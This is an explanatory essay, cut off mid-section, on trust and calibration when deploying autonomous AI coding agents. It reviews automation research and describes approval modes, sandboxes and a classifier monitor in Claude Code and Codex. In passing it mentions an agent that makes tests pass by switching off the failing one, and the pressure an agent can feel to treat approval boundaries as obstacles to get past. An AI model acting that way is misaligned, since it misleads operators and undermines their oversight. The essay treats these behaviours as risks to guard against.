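# Trust, confidence and irreversible mistakes in deploying autonomous AI agents

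## What does it mean to trust an AI agent with an action?

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools that change files, accounts or other systems. A chatbot can tell someone how to edit a file, run a command or send a message, but an agent does these things itself. Many agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, write and run software. People who build or run agents have to decide which actions an agent may take without asking, and some actions are irreversible, such as deleting the only copy of a database. Research on that decision draws on older work about trust between colleagues and trust in machines such as autopilots, and increasingly on experience with agents themselves.

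Suppose a small company runs a web service for booking appointments. It also keeps a test copy, which is the same program with invented customers, so nobody loses an appointment if something goes wrong there. Customers who try to change the date of a booking get an error, so a developer asks a coding agent to find and fix the fault in the test copy.

The model receives that sentence along with standing instructions and a list of tools, such as tools for reading files, editing them and running commands. It produces a tool call, which is structured text that names a tool and gives the details needed to use it, such as which error log to read. The model cannot open the log itself, so an ordinary program carries out the call and returns the result as text, from which the model produces the next call. After a few rounds, the model has used the log to find a faulty line, and it begins to change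 the system without the developer typing anything more. One call rewrites the line, and another deletes the bookings table in the test database and rebuilds it with a corrected date column. The last call runs the automatic tests.

The agent's builder is the person or team that designed it, connected it to its tools and decided that it was ready for use. Its operator is the developer who gives it the task and supervises it, and one person often does both jobs. Before executing a tool call, the surrounding program can pause and show the operator an approval prompt, a request to allow or refuse that one action. Under an auto-approve setting, it does not pause for the operator. The builder or the operator can also confine the job to a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what the agent can reach. The sandbox might include the project's folder and the test database but not the internet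 or the live bookings. The operator can use the approval prompt to stop the command that deletes the table, and if the command does run, the sandbox limits which tables it can delete.

### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

If the operator lets that command run, most people would say the operator trusts the agent. "Trust" can mean several things, and the two definitions researchers cite most often describe different ones.

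In *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, a paper about people at work, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) define trust as "the willingness of a party to be vulnerable to the actions of another party", where the first party expects the second to do something important and may be unable to monitor or control it. Trust here means being willing to take a risk, and actually taking it is a further step. They meant the definition for a trusted party that seems to act with a will of its own, so it fits software awkwardly.

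*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on people and machines, widened the idea. It defines trust as the "attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the individual could come to harm. The "agent" can be a person or a piece of automation. The review places trust in a sequence taken from the social psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs about the machine lead to an attitude, the attitude leads to an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. Trust is the attitude in this sequence, and reliance, such as letting an agent act unchecked, is the behaviour.

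The definitions are one step apart in that sequence, since willingness is closer to an intention than to an attitude. *Trust Us*, a paper that compares the two, describes the intention as the result of weighing the attitude against the perceived risk. In the booking fault, the operator may think as highly of the agent at ten o'clock, when it is working on the test copy, as at eleven, when it is working on the live service. The operator becomes less willing to let it delete a table because the risk has risen. If "trust" refers only to the attitude, an operator can trust an agent and still withhold a permission.

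Trustworthiness, unlike either of these, is a property of the agent. Mayer and colleagues divide it into ability (competence in some area), benevolence (goodwill towards the person who trusts) and integrity (adherence to principles that this person accepts). Lee and See use three counterparts that don't require goodwill from a machine: performance (what the automation does, and how reliably), process (whether the way it works suits the situation) and purpose (whether people are using it for what its designers intended). Suppose the agent makes the booking tests pass nine times in ten, but sometimes does so by switching off the test that fails. An operator who reads only the test result will see good performance and miss the bad process.

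Trustworthiness, trust and reliance can each change while the other two stay the same. The company that supplies the model might replace it overnight with a version that handles database commands worse. The agent is then less trustworthy, but an operator who hasn't noticed trusts it and uses it as before. Or the operator might read that an agent at another firm destroyed customer data. Trust may well fall, since Lee and See count reputation and gossip among its influences, but the agent works as before, and an operator whose employer fixes the settings goes on using it in the same way. Reliance changes alone when an operator, late on a Friday and after thirty approval prompts, turns on auto-approve in order to go home, even though their opinion of the agent hasn't improved. According to Lee and See, trust guides reliance but doesn't determine it, because workload, lack of time and confidence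 in one's own skill also affect what people do.

An operator can rely on an agent in a sandbox while hardly trusting it. Mayer and colleagues describe an employee who works smoothly with a distrusted colleague because a powerful manager would punish any foul play. The employee looks trusting but has little to lose. An operator who leaves an agent running all night in a sealed copy of the service is in much the same position. Mayer and colleagues also borrow the sociologist Niklas Luhmann's distinction between trust and confidence. For Luhmann, trust requires a person to recognise a risk and choose to take it. Someone who leaves home every morning without a weapon, and never considers the alternative, has only confidence. An operator who never looked at an auto-approve setting that was on by default is also closer to confidence than to trust.

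Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, point out that researchers usually measure well-calibrated trust and appropriate reliance in much the same way, for example by counting how often people follow an AI system's predictions. A count of auto-approved sessions also measures reliance, and on its own it is weak evidence of what the operators believed.

### Calibrated trust

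Trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable the agent is at the task. Trust that exceeds the agent's reliability is over-trust, and trust that falls short of it is under-trust, which Lee and See call distrust.

| | Agent reliable on this task | Agent unreliable on this task |
|---|---|---|
| **High trust** | Calibrated: the operator delegates and usually gets a sound result | Over-trust: the operator lets faulty actions through |
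| **Low trust** | Under-trust: the operator redoes or rechecks sound work, or does without the agent | Calibrated: the operator checks closely, or does the job by hand |

An operator who expects little of a poor agent is as well calibrated as one who expects a lot of a good one. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind framework for handing tasks to agents, adds that people who delegate also need a fair idea of their own abilities, since the alternative is often to do the work themselves. A developer who would probably botch the table by hand has a reason to delegate that a database specialist lacks.

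Trust in an agent can be right on average without distinguishing the tasks it does well from those it does badly. Lee and See say trust has poor resolution when an agent's capability varies widely but a person's trust barely changes with it. They also ask how specific trust is, meaning whether it attaches to a particular function or to the whole system, and whether it keeps up with changes over time and between situations. The operator who has watched the agent find twenty faulty lines has good evidence about its ability to find faulty lines, but little about its ability to rebuild a database table, which is a different skill. Mayer and colleagues make the same point about people, using the example of a technical expert whom a firm would trust to do an analysis but not to approach an important customer.

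Whether to trust an agent with an action depends as much on what the agent is permitted to do as on the task. Drafting an email, for example, needs less authority than sending one. Suppose an agent picks the wrong database once in a hundred runs and its operator knows that rate, so the operator's trust is perfectly calibrated. The operator could still sensibly let the agent run when it has only the test database's password, but refuse when the same folder contains the live database's password. V, Sharma and colleagues (2026) make this argument in *Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents*, using a software patch that repairs a failing test. If a developer reads the patch before accepting it, the developer needs evidence that it is correct and fits the surrounding code. If the agent commits the same patch without review, it matters more how bad a failure would be, how soon anyone would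 notice and how easily the system would recover. The agent's consistency also matters more, because it will make the next decision unsupervised. Tomašev and colleagues likewise tie the authority an agent should get to features of the task, including how serious a failure would be, how easily someone can check the result and whether anyone can reverse it.

Benk and Sokol object to the whole idea of calibration because it presupposes a stable and knowable standard of correctness, which many real decisions lack. The date fault has such a standard, since the booking either moves or does not. The task "make the booking system easier to maintain" has none, and the operator's idea of what counts as easier may change while reading the agent's proposals. Benk and Sokol are writing about tools that give advice, and their point applies only partly to agents, since deleting the live bookings would be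 a mistake by anyone's standard. But their observation that delegating is one of several strategies for handling uncertainty does apply. An operator can adopt a flat rule that no agent touches live data, or can proceed in small steps, and so avoid having to judge so precisely how trustworthy the agent is.

### From advice to action without notice

An operator can hand over control in degrees, and the best-known scale of those degrees comes from Sheridan and Verplank's MIT report, *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978). The report reviewed how people control undersea vehicles from a distance, and in particular how they supervise partly autonomous ones. According to the book *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, Sheridan and Verplank offered the scale in reply to the popular notion that a system is either automated or not, and never intended it as guidance for design.

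The scale has ten levels. In its usual later wording, the person does everything at level 1. At levels 2 to 4 the computer gives advice, offering a full set of options, then a short list, then a single recommendation. At level 5 it carries out its recommendation if the person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto the action. At levels 7 to 9 the computer acts first and then informs the person always (level 7), only on request (level 8) or only if it decides to (level 9). At level 10 it decides and acts without regard to the person.

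Today's permission settings mostly fall near the middle of the range. Anthropic's *Permission modes* describes six modes for Claude Code, and OpenAI lists three common approval policies for Codex. The levels in the table are approximate.

| Setting | What happens when the agent is about to act | Nearest level |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code: plan | The agent investigates and proposes changes; edits normally wait until the operator approves the plan | 4 |
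| Claude Code: Manual | The operator gets a prompt before most edits, commands and network access | 5 |
| Claude Code: acceptEdits | File changes in the working folder go ahead; most other commands bring up a prompt | 7 for files, 5 for the rest |
| Claude Code: auto | A second model allows or blocks actions | 7, with a reviewer |
| Claude Code: dontAsk | Pre-approved actions go ahead; the program refuses any that would need a prompt | 7 for a fixed list |
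| Claude Code: bypassPermissions | Nearly everything goes ahead | 7 or 8 |
| Codex: untrusted | The operator gets a prompt before any command outside a trusted set | 5 for those commands |
| Codex: on-request | The agent works freely inside the sandbox; leaving it requires approval | 7 inside, 5 at the edge |
| Codex: never | No prompts appear | 7 or 8 |

Whether an unprompted session counts as level 7 or level 8 depends largely on whether the operator is watching. The record of actions scrolls past on the screen, but an operator who is away learns of them only by going back to look. The names of settings can also mislead. For example, acceptEdits mode allows not only edits but also the standard commands for deleting files and folders inside the working folder, all without approval.

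Sheridan and Verplank's scale describes one person and one computer, but Claude Code's auto mode adds a second model, an automated reviewer that Anthropic calls a classifier. It checks actions before they run and blocks those that go beyond the request, target unfamiliar systems or seem to follow from hostile text the agent has read. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the operator, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Codex has a similar option, in which a separate agent judges requests to leave the sandbox. OpenAI keeps the two roles apart because optimising an agent to complete its task creates pressure to treat an approval boundary as another obstacle to get past. With either product, the operator has to trust both the system that acts and the one that checks it.

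In August 2026 Anthropic began making auto mode the default on some subscriptions, and by late November it was the default for interactive terminal sessions on every plan. A new operator who changes nothing therefore now starts at about level 7 instead of about level 5.

The ten-level scale leaves out reach, meaning what an agent is technically able to do. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* treats reach as a separate layer, set by the sandbox mode, while the approval policy sets when the agent must stop and ask. An operator who combines the "never" approval policy with a read-only sandbox gets an agent that asks for nothing and cannot edit a file. Combining "never" with the mode that OpenAI labels "danger-full-access" removes the limits on files and network as well as the prompts. Neither agent asks for approval, so the scale cannot separate them by how often they ask, though only the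 second could delete the live bookings. Anthropic also separates modes from isolation, and adds rules that forbid particular tools or actions in every mode, including bypassPermissions.

### What builders and operators can see

The builder of the booking agent and its operator make different decisions about whether to trust it. The builder decides in advance, for many cases at once, which model to use, which tools to connect and what the agent may do unasked. The evidence for these decisions is rates from test runs and logs, such as the share of faults the agent fixes. The builder of a widely used agent will never see this company's folders. The operator decides about one action on one system. Operators may know that an old password in the project folder still opens the live database, which no test of the agent could have revealed, but they seldom know how often the agent goes wrong for everyone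 else.

Sometimes the builder has to answer the operator's questions ahead of time. When a program starts Claude Code with nobody at the keyboard, the run begins in Manual mode unless the builder has chosen another mode. The software blocks any call that needs approval unless the builder has supplied a rule or code that grants it. The builder of a nightly repair job must therefore decide before the run whether the agent may rebuild a table.

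Employers decide too, since an administrator can turn auto mode off for a whole organisation. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes how the company confines its own staff's agents to the read-only and workspace-write sandboxes and blocks network destinations it does not want them to reach. An operator there may trust Codex completely and still be unable to give it full access. V and colleagues treat an organisation's trust in an agent as a separate case, with its own concerns about governance, accountability and the long life of what the agent produces.

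A builder's rates and an operator's local knowledge cannot replace each other, and Anthropic's advice on auto mode reflects this. Anthropic made the mode its default based on builder's evidence, from both its own tests and outside ones. In the same announcement, it still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves when the stakes are high and the changes affect production infrastructure, the live systems that customers use.

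## What did studies of earlier automation find about trust and monitoring?

Operators who let an agent handle small tasks alone and review only its high-stakes actions assume that a person who has stopped watching a machine can start again when it matters. Researchers tested this assumption decades before language models existed, mostly with people who flew simulated aircraft or ran simulated factories. The machines were far simpler than an AI agent, so researchers could control exactly when a machine failed and record what people did next.

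### How trust falls and recovers

In articles published in 1987 and 1994, Muir argued that people come to trust a machine much as they come to trust a partner. Trust begins with predictability, when a person can anticipate what the machine will do. Then comes dependability, when the machine has behaved consistently for a while, and finally faith, a general judgement that the machine will do what is needed.

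Muir and Moray tested this model in two experiments, reported in *Trust in automation. Part II* (1996). Participants supervised a simulated industrial process and could leave a job to the automation or do it by hand. Their ratings of trust depended mainly on how competent the automation seemed. Any sign of incompetence lowered the ratings, even a fault that didn't affect the overall performance of the process. Participants used the automation when they trusted it, took over when they distrusted it, and watched it less the more they trusted it.

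The stages did not appear in the expected order. According to Lee and See, faith mattered early in these experiments because participants had read what the automation was for before using it. Researchers who later repeated the procedure with undergraduates found yet another pattern, in which dependability best predicted overall trust throughout. Lee and See conclude that trust develops in no fixed sequence and depends on the information a person has at the time. Someone who installs a coding agent after reading its maker's announcement knows what the agent is meant to do but has not yet seen how it performs.

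Lee and Moray followed trust over time in a simulated pasteurisation plant. When a fault was brief, participants' trust fell and then recovered. When it persisted, trust went on falling until they understood the fault and learned to work around it. Neither change was immediate, and Lee and See report that a first-order differential equation describes the pattern. In its simplest form, such an equation reads:

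$$\frac{dT}{dt} = \frac{T^{*} - T}{\tau}$$

Here *T* is a person's current trust, *T\** is the level at which it would settle if the machine kept performing as it does now, and *τ*, the time constant, sets how slowly trust approaches that level. Suppose trust is at 80 out of 100 when a lasting fault lowers the settling level to 40, and the time constant is five runs of the plant. Trust falls fastest just after the fault, reaching about 55 after five runs and about 45 after ten.

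Trust did not recover fully in Lee and Moray's plant after the fault was repaired, although it should have climbed back along the same kind of curve. Lee and See suggest that this may be partly because people controlling a pump by hand can't see how well the automatic controller would now do the job. Distrust can sustain itself in this way, since a person who doesn't use a machine gets little evidence that might change their mind. Two people who start with slightly different opinions can end up with very different ones, because one switches the automation on and sees it work while the other never switches it on.

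*Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (Lee, 1992) reports four experiments with a simulated pasteurisation plant. Participants tended to hand over control when their trust in the automatic controllers exceeded their confidence in their own manual control, and to keep it when their self-confidence was greater. A statistical model that combined their ratings of trust and self-confidence with each person's standing bias accounted for between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variance in how much they used three controllers.

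This self-confidence may have little to do with skill. Lee and See describe an experiment by Liu, Fuld and Wickens in which the automation reproduced participants' own behaviour, so it performed exactly as well as they did. Participants still had more confidence in themselves. In a study of a car navigation aid, errors reduced trust more among drivers in a city they knew than among drivers in an unfamiliar one. By the same logic, a developer who knows a codebase well may stop using an agent after a mistake that a newcomer would forgive.

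### What people base their trust on

People infer one of Lee and See's three bases of trust (performance, process and purpose) from another. An operator who sees an agent's repairs hold up may guess that its methods are sound, and an operator who understands its methods can guess how it will do on an unfamiliar fault. Trust tends to be stable when it has several bases but can collapse when it has only one. It also suffers when the bases conflict. Workers lose trust in a manager whose actions contradict the manager's stated intentions, and operators would probably lose trust in an agent that deletes files freely when its maker advertises it as cautious.

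A machine's worst behaviour affects trust more than its typical behaviour does, and the predictability of a fault matters about as much as its size. In the plant experiments, a small fault with erratic results lowered trust more than a large fault that always produced the same error. People will even rely on faulty automation if they know what the fault is. An agent that writes dates in the American order one time in fifty makes fewer mistakes than one that always does, but it is harder to work with because its operator can't correct for the error as easily.

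How well people can distinguish a system's good functions from its bad ones when deciding what to trust (the resolution and specificity of their trust) depends partly on how the system divides up its work. When one automatic controller failed, participants didn't lose trust in a similar controller that worked independently. But Muir and Moray found that distrust did spread from one function to another within the same component. Trust with low temporal specificity changes only in response to long-term changes in a machine, so it adjusts late. People then keep relying on a machine that has become worse, or keep avoiding one that has improved, and their reliance may swing back and forth.

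Few people calculate how much to trust automation. Lee and See describe three ways people form trust. They can weigh evidence (analytic), judge by category, rule or reputation (analogical), or respond emotionally, and Lee and See consider the emotional process the most powerful. In one experiment, people who heard false alarms responded more slowly to later warnings, but the effect disappeared when they heard gossip that false alarms were rarer than they really were.

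### Misuse, disuse and the tasks left over

In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley named the ways in which the use of automation goes wrong. Misuse is relying on automation too much, which leads people to monitor badly or make biased decisions. Lee and See give the example of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew let a malfunctioning navigation system take the ship off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Disuse is neglecting automation that would have helped, as when operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers.

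Parasuraman and Riley blame much of the disuse of automation on false alarms, particularly when designers fail to account for how rare the danger is. Suppose a fault occurs on one flight in 1,000, and a warning system never misses it but also sounds on 1% of healthy flights. Over 1,000 flights it will sound about eleven times, and about ten of those will be false alarms. Pilots could reasonably learn to ignore this system, even though it is right on about 99% of flights.

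Their other term, abuse, refers to designers and managers automating a function without due regard for how this affects the people who remain, whose role becomes a by-product of the automation. Abuse can lead to both misuse and disuse. Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) had already explained how this happens in factories and power stations.

Bainbridge argues that designers' own mistakes can be a major source of operating problems, even though designers regard the human operator as inefficient and unreliable and want to remove the operator from the system. Designers also cannot automate everything. The operator is left with the tasks they could not work out how to automate, which may be an arbitrary collection with little designed support.

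The operator is left mostly to watch the machine and take over when it goes wrong. Taking over requires manual skill, which fades without use, so a former expert who has only been watching may overcorrect and make the process oscillate. It also requires knowledge of how the process behaves, which people build up and retain by controlling it. Finally, the operator needs a sense of what the plant is doing at that moment. Operators of manually controlled plants might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get this sense, but an operator just summoned by an alarm has to act without it. The process is probably also behaving unusually by then, so the operator needs more skill than usual.

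Monitoring an automated system is also hard. Bainbridge cites research showing that even highly motivated people cannot effectively watch a display where little happens for more than about half an hour. An automatic alarm can detect problems instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working. Managers can require operators to log the readings, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

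A company installs an automatic controller because it can decide faster than a person, take more into account and apply more exact criteria. For the same reasons, even an alert person can't check each decision as the controller makes it, and can only judge whether the decisions look acceptable. If the company chose the controller because human judgement wasn't good enough, it is not obvious why human judgement should settle a disagreement between the two.

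Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automation, which rarely needs a person, may require the greatest investment in training people. She suggests that operators control the process by hand for part of each shift, or else practise on a simulator. She also suggests that automatic systems should fail obviously, since a controller that compensates for a growing fault can hide the fault until nobody can control it. If a process is simple and cheap to shut down, the shutdown should be automatic. If a failure would unfold within seconds, the response has to be automatic and reliable. Bainbridge says engineers should not build the process if they can't provide such a response and failure would be unacceptable.

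Much of this is reasoning from scattered studies and plant practice. Bainbridge mentions a plant where operators switched the process to manual at night unless managers were present. The anecdote shows that some people will resist being left only to monitor, but it doesn't show how often they resist or how much worse they get at monitoring.

### Watching a machine that seldom surprises

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, measured how well people monitor an automated system. Forty people used a flight simulation on a personal computer in four 30-minute sessions. They did a tracking task by hand and managed the fuel while an automated routine monitored for system malfunctions. The routine missed some, which participants had to catch. The share it detected stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level,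 and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others.

After about 20 minutes, people using an automated routine with constant reliability were substantially worse at catching its failures than people using one whose reliability varied. Some of the constant routines had low reliability, so consistency could dull attention even when performance was poor. When participants had no other tasks, they caught failures very efficiently with either kind of routine. The lapse therefore required both constant reliability and competing work, a combination that can also arise when someone answers email while an AI agent runs.

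Parasuraman's group wondered whether inexperienced participants or an unrealistic number of failures explained the result, so they repeated the experiment with highly experienced pilots, and with infrequent faults. They found the same pattern. Handing the monitoring job back to participants for ten minutes was a partial remedy, and they were substantially better at detecting automation failures afterwards.

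A complacent personality does not seem to explain the lapses. Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman used a questionnaire to measure people's general tendency to be complacent about automation. When the automation's reliability was constant, people who scored as more complacent caught 53.4% of the failures, compared with 18.7% for those who scored as less complacent. Lee and See cautiously suggest that people who trust readily may also be better at adjusting their trust. Whatever the reason, choosing the most suspicious candidates to supervise a machine might make the supervision worse.

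*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review of such research by Parasuraman and Manzey, connected complacency with automation bias, the tendency to let an automated aid's output replace one's own search for information. This bias leads people to overlook problems when the aid gives no warning (errors of omission) and to follow its wrong recommendations (errors of commission). The review found that both complacency and automation bias occur in experts as well as beginners. It also found that simple practice does not overcome complacency, and that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias, which affects teams as well as individuals. Telling people to be careful is therefore a weak safeguard. The ten minutes of manual work may have helped because they changed what people were doing, which an instruction does not.

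Someone who misses a failure was not necessarily complacent. Checking takes time, and Moray argued that a person who checks only occasionally may be sensibly balancing that time against the chance of a failure. Suppose an agent makes one mistake in 1,000 runs, each mistake takes 100 minutes to repair, and each check takes a minute. Checking every run would then take 1,000 minutes to save 100 minutes of repairs. If the mistake destroys the only copy of the bookings, checking every run may be well worth it, even though the failure rate is the same. An operator who formed their checking habits on repairable mistakes has had no reason to notice this difference.

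The harm from a failure also depends on how much of the job the machine does. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens divided automation into four types: gathering information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying out an action. *Human performance consequences of stages and levels of automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) combined 18 experiments to see what happens as a machine does more of the job. More automation improved routine performance and, less consistently, reduced people's workload. When the automation failed, people who had more of it performed worse and were less aware of what was going on. These problems seemed most likely to appear once automation moved from analysing information to selecting actions, which an AI agent does whenever it chooses its next command.

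### When people see an algorithm make a mistake

The plant and cockpit studies show people relying too much on machines, but people also abandon machines that outperform them. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) ran five studies in which participants watched a statistical model, a person, both or neither make forecasts. Participants then chose whether their payment would depend on the model's future forecasts or a person's. Those who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it outperform the person. They lost confidence in a model faster than in a human forecaster who made the same mistake.

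Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) reported something close to the opposite in *Algorithm Appreciation*. In six experiments, people gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from a person. They did so when estimating quantities in a picture and forecasting the popularity of songs. The preference weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. People who made forecasts for a living discounted the algorithm's advice more than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result.

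These results conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. Logg and colleagues' participants took advice without first seeing the algorithm fail, whereas Dietvorst and colleagues showed participants its failures. People may expect a lot from an algorithm and then rely on it less when it falls short. Lee and See had already described this pattern in work by Dzindolet and colleagues, whose participants expected automation to be perfect and stopped using it when they found it wasn't. The effect of self-confidence in Logg and colleagues' experiments is also consistent with the results from Lee's pasteurisation plant.

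Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, studied a setting closer to general-purpose AI. They told 240 American adults that one AI assistant would help them with three tasks: checking grammar, planning a day's travel and answering questions about pictures. The assistant's answers were scripted to be right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures. In each of ten rounds per task, participants chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer, then saw the correct answer and estimated how likely the AI was to be right next time.

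Participants carried their opinions from one task to the next. Each additional ten points of belief in the AI at the end of one task went with about three more points at the start of the next, or about four in a simpler analysis. Biswas and colleagues count this as irrational because their benchmark assumes that a person should start afresh on an unrelated task. That seems too strict, since the same system was supposedly doing all three tasks and a reasonable person could treat its grammar as some evidence about its travel planning. In this experiment, though, carrying over a good opinion of the AI from pictures to grammar would have been a serious mistake.

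Within a task, the researchers compared each change of belief with the change that Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, would prescribe:

$$\Delta b = \frac{f - m}{n_0 + t}$$

In the formula, *f* is 1 if the AI's latest answer was right and 0 if it was wrong, *m* is the rational belief before that answer, *t* is the number of answers seen so far, and *n*₀ measures how firmly the person held their starting opinion. Biswas and colleagues calculated *n*₀ from what participants said beforehand they would believe after one right answer and after one wrong one. If someone starts at 70% with an *n*₀ of 9 and the AI's first answer is wrong, their belief should fall by 7 points under the formula, to 63%. Participants typically moved about half as far as they should have, which would leave this person at about 66%.

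This slow adjustment can be consistent with people abandoning an algorithm after seeing it err, because the studies measured different things. Dietvorst and colleagues recorded a choice, which a small change of opinion can reverse. Someone who gives the AI a 62% chance of success and themselves 60% needs to lose only a few points of confidence in the AI to take the job back.

When Biswas and colleagues analysed participants' belief in the AI and their self-confidence together, ten extra points of belief in the AI raised the odds of delegating by roughly 21%, and ten extra points of self-confidence lowered them by roughly 14%. People therefore made a similar comparison with an AI assistant to the one they made in a pasteurisation plant. But these participants were delegating quiz questions for a small bonus, and they learned the correct answer after each one. An operator whose agent has reorganised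 a codebase may not learn for months whether it did the job well.

### Do these findings apply to AI agents?

The findings about attention probably apply best to AI agents, because they depend more on people than on the machine. An agent's operator often has other work to do, and the agent may go for days without an obvious failure, much as the automated routine did in the 1993 experiment. *AI and the ironies of automation*, an essay for software practitioners, applies Bainbridge's argument to office work in which agents do the job and a person monitors them. Detection rates from flight simulators should not be applied to developers, however, because an agent's error may be one plausible line among two hundred, whereas a simulated gauge either moves or doesn't.

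Bainbridge's account of taking over applies only partly to coding agents. An operator can usually pause a coding agent and read for an hour, which a pilot in the air can't do. Bainbridge notes that people working without time pressure can be impressive problem solvers, so an operator who notices a fault early may handle it well despite being out of practice. But pausing doesn't help once the agent has run a command that deletes a table in less than a second. This is one of the failures Bainbridge describes as too fast for a person to intervene, so protection has to be automatic and already in place.

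The plant studies on how trust follows a machine's performance are harder to apply to AI agents. The automatic controllers in those studies did a few fixed jobs, and a participant who met a persistent fault could learn its pattern and work around it. An agent may meet a combination of files, instructions and tools that nobody has tried before, so its past faults are less useful for predicting the next one. Its maker may also replace the underlying model, and *T\** can then jump before *T* has caught up with its previous value. If an operator's trust takes three months to adjust and a new model arrives every two, that trust is always based partly on experience with earlier models.

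Plant workers could also tell functions apart more easily. Each pump had its own controller, so participants could blame one without blaming the other. An agent that edits code, writes email and manages a database does all three in the same voice and through the same window, so an operator has little reason to form a separate opinion of how well it does each task. Biswas and colleagues' results are consistent with this. They also cite Richardson and colleagues, who found that people who had seen one algorithm perform badly became less willing to use unrelated ones.

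An agent's fluent language can affect how much operators trust it, a problem that pump controllers did not pose. Lee and See report that people respond socially to computers, and more readily attribute intentions to them as they take on human characteristics such as speech. Users with dominant personalities tend to prefer software that tells them what they should definitely do, while submissive users prefer suggestions, and neither preference has anything to do with accuracy. A plant operator who wanted to understand a controller could study its fixed algorithm. An agent's operator can ask it why it chose a command, but the answer is more output from the same model, so it is weak evidence about the process that produced the command. The operator may still feel that they understand the agent, and trust it more as a result.

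All these difficulties concern how to make trust match reliability, but Benk and Sokol argue in a 2026 paper that designers of decision tools often shouldn't make this their main goal. They describe a hiker at a fork in a foggy trail, with a storm coming. A tool recommends the left-hand path because it is shorter. It is shorter, so the hiker's trust is well placed, but the path has no trees for shelter, and the hiker slips on the wet ground and injures their head. Perhaps the hiker should have waited, turned back or asked someone more experienced. A designer who measured only whether the hiker was right to trust the tool would miss those options.

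Benk and Sokol borrow a distinction from decision theory between small-world problems, where a person can list the options and their possible consequences, and large-world problems, where the person doesn't know them all and may not be sure of the goal. They think matching trust to reliability is useful for small-world problems. For large-world problems, they want AI tools to help people decide what they are trying to achieve and which strategy to use, as well as which option to pick. For example, a developer deciding whether to let an agent rebuild the bookings table might do better to ask whether the table needs rebuilding, or whether the job could wait until the office closes.

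The paper acknowledges that people have a strong habit of judging a decision by its outcome rather than its process, and that few would call the injured hiker's decision a success. It offers an argument rather than an experiment, and it doesn't claim that trust is irrelevant. Even when the larger decision is open-ended, an operator may still have to take an agent's word on whether a working backup exists, and that trust needs to be accurate.

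## How do builders become confident in an agent, and how often are they wrong?

Builders have to decide whether an agent is ready before most of its rare failures have occurred. They usually rely on demonstrations, test suites, benchmark scores, their own use of the agent and the agent's reports of success. These can show that the agent is able to do a job, but they are much weaker evidence about a failure that occurs once in several hundred runs. Even one such failure may be irreversible if the agent can delete things permanently.

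### What builders go by

A demonstration shows that the agent can do a task at least once. The presenter usually picks the task and may have rehearsed it, so success is a poor guide to how the agent would do on tasks somebody else picked.

A test suite is a set of automatic checks that the builder can rerun after every change. It is good at catching known faults that return, but it covers only what somebody thought to test. The tests for the booking agent might confirm that an appointment moved to the right date but not check whether the customer got two reminders. Some developers rely on even less. *Vibe Coding* (Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues, 2026) reviews the practice of describing a program in ordinary language and judging the result by running it instead of reading the code. Running a program tests only the cases the developer happens to try, so it is likely to miss a rare failure.

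Benchmarks are standard sets of tasks with fixed scoring, so builders can easily compare models and repeat the comparison. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, warns that benchmark results may overstate how well models perform in ordinary use and may favour tasks that are easy to score. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (Lobentanzer, 2026) gives a medical example of a large gap between a developer's own score and an outside one. The software company Epic reported scores of 0.76 to 0.83 for a model that predicts sepsis. The score is the chance that the model rates a randomly chosen patient with sepsis as being at higher risk than one without it, so a coin toss would score 0.5. When outside researchers checked the model on 38,455 hospital stays, it scored 0.63, and at a working alert threshold it missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis.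 The sepsis model is not an agent, but a hospital that bought it on Epic's figures was in much the same position as a builder who chooses a model by its benchmark scores.

Benchmark scores also tend to count single attempts. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, arranged in families of four closely related versions. The best five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When a model had to be right every time, across repeated attempts and related versions, the same five averaged 85.8%. They mostly lacked consistency rather than ability, since all five reached 100% when one success in four was enough.

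These figures don't transfer directly to coding agents. The questions were single-turn, without tools, and the researchers built each family from a question that at least one of five models had got wrong. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. But the result does show that any single-try score is ambiguous. If a model scores 97% because it always fails the same 3% of questions, it will get 97% of questions right four times running. If it instead has an independent 3% chance of failing each question on each try, the figure is about 89%. A builder can identify a fixed set of questions that the agent fails and keep it away from them, which is much harder when the failures vary from one try to the next.

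When builders use an agent themselves, they see how it handles real work and find many faults. In *The AI Era's Lines of Code?*, a 2026 case study of how engineers spend money on AI, 49% of the 67 substantive answers about what caused lost time described output that was wrong, plausible but wrong, or poor. But everyday use doesn't show how many faults people missed.

### How much a clean record proves

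Suppose an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and a single wrong step ruins the job. If the steps are independent, its chance of completing 100 of them without an error is

$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$$

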